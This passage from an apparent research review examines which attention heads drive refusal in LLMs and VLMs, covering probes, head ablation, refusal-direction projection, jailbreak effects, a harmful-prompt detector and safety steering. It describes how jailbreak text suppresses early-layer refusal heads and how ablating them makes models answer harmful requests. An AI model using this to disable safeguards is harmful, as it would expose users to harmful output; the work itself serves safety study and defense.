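Neither score measures whether the change makes an answer more likely, so a head that only altered the wording of refusals could also score highly. Zhou and colleagues argue that refusals are so uniform that any departure from them probably makes an answer more likely, and they also checked the replies themselves. They found that refusal depends heavily on a few heads, while most heads make almost no difference on their own.

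The ranking also depends on the method used to disable a head. The ten highest-scoring heads in Llama-2-7B-chat hardly overlapped between two methods. Zhou and colleagues suggest that redundancy may hide some important heads, because a head's influence can persist after ablation.

Many of the important heads were the same in Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna, which share a base model. The chat model remained nearly as safe when its attention weights were replaced with those of its base model and everything else was left unchanged. The heads therefore seem to acquire much of their role in refusal during pretraining, although refusal also depends on changes that safety training makes elsewhere in the model.

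### Accurate heads and important heads

Zhou and colleagues report no probe accuracies, so they don't test whether important heads have accurate probes. However, they studied the same 7B chat model in which Wei and colleagues found probes above 95% accuracy on about half of the 1,024 heads. If ten heads were individually important for refusal, they would make up at most about 2% of the heads with accurate probes.

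The ablation by Wei and colleagues comes closer to such a test. At the same level of general ability, removing the heads with the most accurate probes weakened refusal less than removing selected individual weights, but weights are much smaller units than heads. They did not remove random heads or those with the least accurate probes, so the experiment doesn't show whether heads with accurate probes matter more for refusal than others.

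They also found that the weights important for refusal overlap more with those important for general ability in attention layers than in feed-forward layers. Removing a whole head may therefore damage general ability as well as refusal, which would put heads at a disadvantage in this comparison no matter how the researchers chose them.

When Zheng and colleagues ablated heads in a vision-language model, it refused less often. This is some evidence that heads with accurate probes can affect refusal, but they had selected the heads more strictly, by probe accuracy after only two training examples.

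### Projecting refusal back onto heads

In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li start from the model's refusal direction instead of training a classifier on each head. They calculate this direction, r, in a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat, as the difference between the average activations for harmful and benign instructions. If a is a head's activation and W its output matrix, the head adds Wa to the residual stream. The part of this that lies along r is

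r · (Wa) = (Wᵀr) · a

The right-hand side has the same form as a linear probe, with the 128 numbers in Wᵀr as its weights. These weights come from the refusal direction and the model's output matrix, so the score measures how far the head pushes the residual stream towards refusal. A trained probe can use any difference between the two classes, including those that contribute nothing along r.

For earlier layers, Yin and colleagues pass r backwards through the output and value matrices of all heads, one layer at a time. They acknowledge that this approximation leaves out the feed-forward parts. The published procedure also leaves out the direct route, in which the residual stream carries an early head's output unchanged to the middle layers. The scores are therefore rougher for early heads than for those close to the layer where r was calculated.

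They then compare the distributions of a head's scores for two kinds of prompt, f and g, using the overlap coefficient:

overlap = ∫ min(f(s), g(s)) ds

Identical distributions have an overlap of 1, and completely separate ones have an overlap of 0. With equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, the best accuracy a classifier can achieve from the score alone is 1 − overlap/2. Yin and colleagues count a head as separating the two kinds of prompt if the overlap is below 0.5, which corresponds to a best possible accuracy above 75%.

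Only 82 of the 480 heads they analysed in Llama-2 pass this test, whereas even the weakest of Wei and colleagues' trained probes on the same model reached 78%. The studies used different prompts, and the backward projection is approximate, but the results suggest that most heads contain information about harm that contributes little to refusal.

### Heads that respond differently to jailbreaks

Yin and colleagues next compared plain harmful requests with jailbreak versions of the same requests. They kept only pairs in which the model refused the plain version and answered the jailbreak. This left 176 pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2, out of about 10,000 attacks.

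| Heads that separate harmful from benign prompts | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Similar scores under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Lower scores under attack | 21 | 20 |
| Higher scores under attack | 17 | 19 |

More than 60% of the heads whose scores fell are in layers 0 to 3, while most of those whose scores rose are in layers 5 to 12. The pattern also appeared in Llama-3-70B, though with only 40 pairs. The number of heads in each group depends strongly on the threshold. In Llama-3-8B, lowering it to 0.4 leaves seven heads with lower scores and eight with higher ones, and raising it to 0.6 gives 45 and 51.

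To find the source of these changes, the researchers divided each head's score among the tokens of the prompt. The words of the harmful request contributed about equally to the scores in both groups of heads. The attacker's text around the request lowered scores in the group of mostly early-layer heads and raised them in the group of mostly middle-layer heads.

Yin and colleagues interpret the continued activity in the middle layers as a sign that the model still represents the harm. But much of the activity comes from the text the attacker adds around the request, so these heads may partly detect jailbreak-like text. This part of the study used only ordinary instructions as benign prompts. Testing the heads on harmless requests with the same added text would help separate the two explanations.

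Refusal depends on the heads whose activity drops during attacks. Suppressing them made the models answer far more harmful requests, while suppressing random heads had much less effect. The role of the heads that stay active is less certain. Suppressing them reduced the average strength of activations in later layers by 14% in Llama-3 and 18% in Llama-2, but the paper reports no comparison with random heads for this test. The attacks succeeded while these heads were active, so their activity alone was not enough to make the model refuse.

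### A detector that reads persistent activations

The same paper builds a detector from signals that persist when the model is attacked. The detector measures how strongly many components push towards the refusal direction, standardises these measurements using benign prompts, and averages the highest ones. It fits no classifier weights, but the researchers use labelled data to choose the components and the threshold.

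The table compares the detector with the model's own refusals on ten datasets with equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts. The scores are macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for harmful and benign prompts), weighted by dataset size.

| Model | Its own refusals | Detector |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.797 | 0.888 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.664 | 0.752 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.506 | 0.860 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.470 | 0.853 |

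The Llama-3 result is slightly better than the 0.880 scored by WildGuard, a specialised moderation model. The weighted averages depend heavily on SALAD-Bench, which supplies 10,000 of the roughly 25,500 prompts. On that dataset the detector scored 0.964 with Llama-3 and 0.649 with Llama-2, a difference that accounts for about nine tenths of the gap between their averages.

For all these models, the activations separate harmful from benign prompts better than the refusals do, so some of the information that can be read from the activations does not determine whether the model refuses. But the detector doesn't specifically test the middle-layer heads that stay active. For Llama-3-8B, it selects 1,055 components, more than the model's 1,024 heads, and averages the highest 875. It also accepted only 42% of a set of harmless prompts that models often refuse, while the model itself accepted 33%.

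### Steering heads towards safer answers

After finding that their text-trained probes failed on images, Li and colleagues steered heads in three vision-language models to make their answers safer. While the model writes, the method adds a vector to the activations of selected heads in one layer:

new activation = old activation + α · v

The number α sets the strength. They calculated v either as the difference between the average activations for safe and unsafe examples or from the weights of a linear probe. They also tried three kinds of example: refusals and harmful answers to text requests, safe and unsafe instructions with images, and refusals and harmful answers to requests with images.

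They rated each variant with a composite score, the average fall in attack success rate over four safety tests minus three times the average fall in accuracy on two tests of general ability. For the best variant on LLaVA-1.5-7B, this is

45.28 − 3 × 3.645 ≈ 34.35

The composite scores in the table are averages over LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen2-VL-7B. The other two columns are for LLaVA-1.5-7B only.

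| Examples | Vector | Composite score | Attack success, SafeBench | Accuracy, ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | none | 0 | 70.00% | 70.78% |
| Answers to text requests | difference in means | 11.13 | 41.19% | 61.25% |
| Instructions with images | difference in means | 20.15 | 33.95% | 63.28% |
| Answers to requests with images | probe weights | 23.72 | 30.44% | 61.74% |
| Answers to requests with images | difference in means | 31.71 | 22.48% | 63.68% |

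Li and colleagues suggest that text vectors capture only part of the safety information relevant to images. The image vectors come from VLGuard, which also supplies two of the four safety tests, so they have some advantage on those two. But they also did better than text vectors on the other two, SafeBench and MM-SafetyBench. Text vectors still lowered attack success on SafeBench by 29 points, so directions learned from text can affect how a model responds to image prompts, even when text-trained probes on that model fell to chance accuracy.

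Vectors from answers also worked better than vectors from instructions, although both used images from VLGuard. Steering is meant to change behaviour, and the contrast between a refusal and a harmful answer is closer to that behaviour than the contrast between safe and unsafe instructions, which the probes in this literature mostly detect.

Steering along a probe's weights may work less well than steering along the difference in means, because a classifier uses some entries only to cancel noise. Suppose safe and unsafe activations differ by 2 in entry A but not in entry B, and that both entries have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, −0.8), because subtracting part of B removes noise from A. Steering along these weights would change B almost as much as A, although B doesn't differ between the classes. Steering along the difference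 in means would change only A.

The size of the steering effect is uncertain. For the best variant, Li and colleagues report the highest score from their search over layers and strengths, so that score is probably somewhat optimistic. They judged answers with the Perspective API, which detects toxic language, so an evasive or garbled answer could count as safe. Vectors from LLaVA also worked well in InternVL2-8B, which uses a different language model. This could mean that the two models share a safety direction, but disturbing the heads in other ways might also suppress harmful answers. Steering with random vectors of the same length would have helped distinguish these explanations.

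### What probe accuracy predicts

Li and colleagues considered choosing heads by probe accuracy. They trained probes to separate safe from unsafe answers to image prompts, and found that average accuracy stayed above 90% from the sixth layer onwards, with little difference between heads. They therefore chose a proportion of the heads in a layer, 70%, instead of particular heads, so the study doesn't test whether heads with more accurate probes steer better.

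It does show that accuracy says little about which layer to steer. These are the composite scores for LLaVA-1.5-7B at the same strength:

| Layer | 4 | 9 | 14 | 19 | 24 | 29 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite score | 9.5 | 27.5 | 29.4 | 34.3 | 19.0 | 12.7 | 3.1 |

The scores fall by a factor of eleven from layer 9 to layer 31, although probes do well throughout. Part of the decline in late layers comes from lost general ability, which a probe doesn't measure. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports an extreme case outside safety, in which a probe was 100% accurate in all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, but the effects of interventions were by far most concentrated in the early layers and were largest in layer 5.

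The jailbreak experiments also show a difference between a head's accuracy and its causal importance. Most of the heads whose suppression weakens refusal are in earlier layers than those where harmful and benign prompts differ most clearly. These early heads separate the two kinds of prompt, so a probe might well identify them as candidates, but ranking heads by accuracy would probably favour others.

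High accuracy is therefore a weak predictor of causal importance, because far more heads carry the signal than affect refusal on their own. The counting experiment shows that low accuracy does not rule out causal importance either. For Llama-2-7B-chat, researchers could measure the relationship directly by comparing each head's probe accuracy with its importance score. They would need more test prompts than Wei and colleagues used, and would have to disable heads in groups as well as singly to find those that can replace one another.
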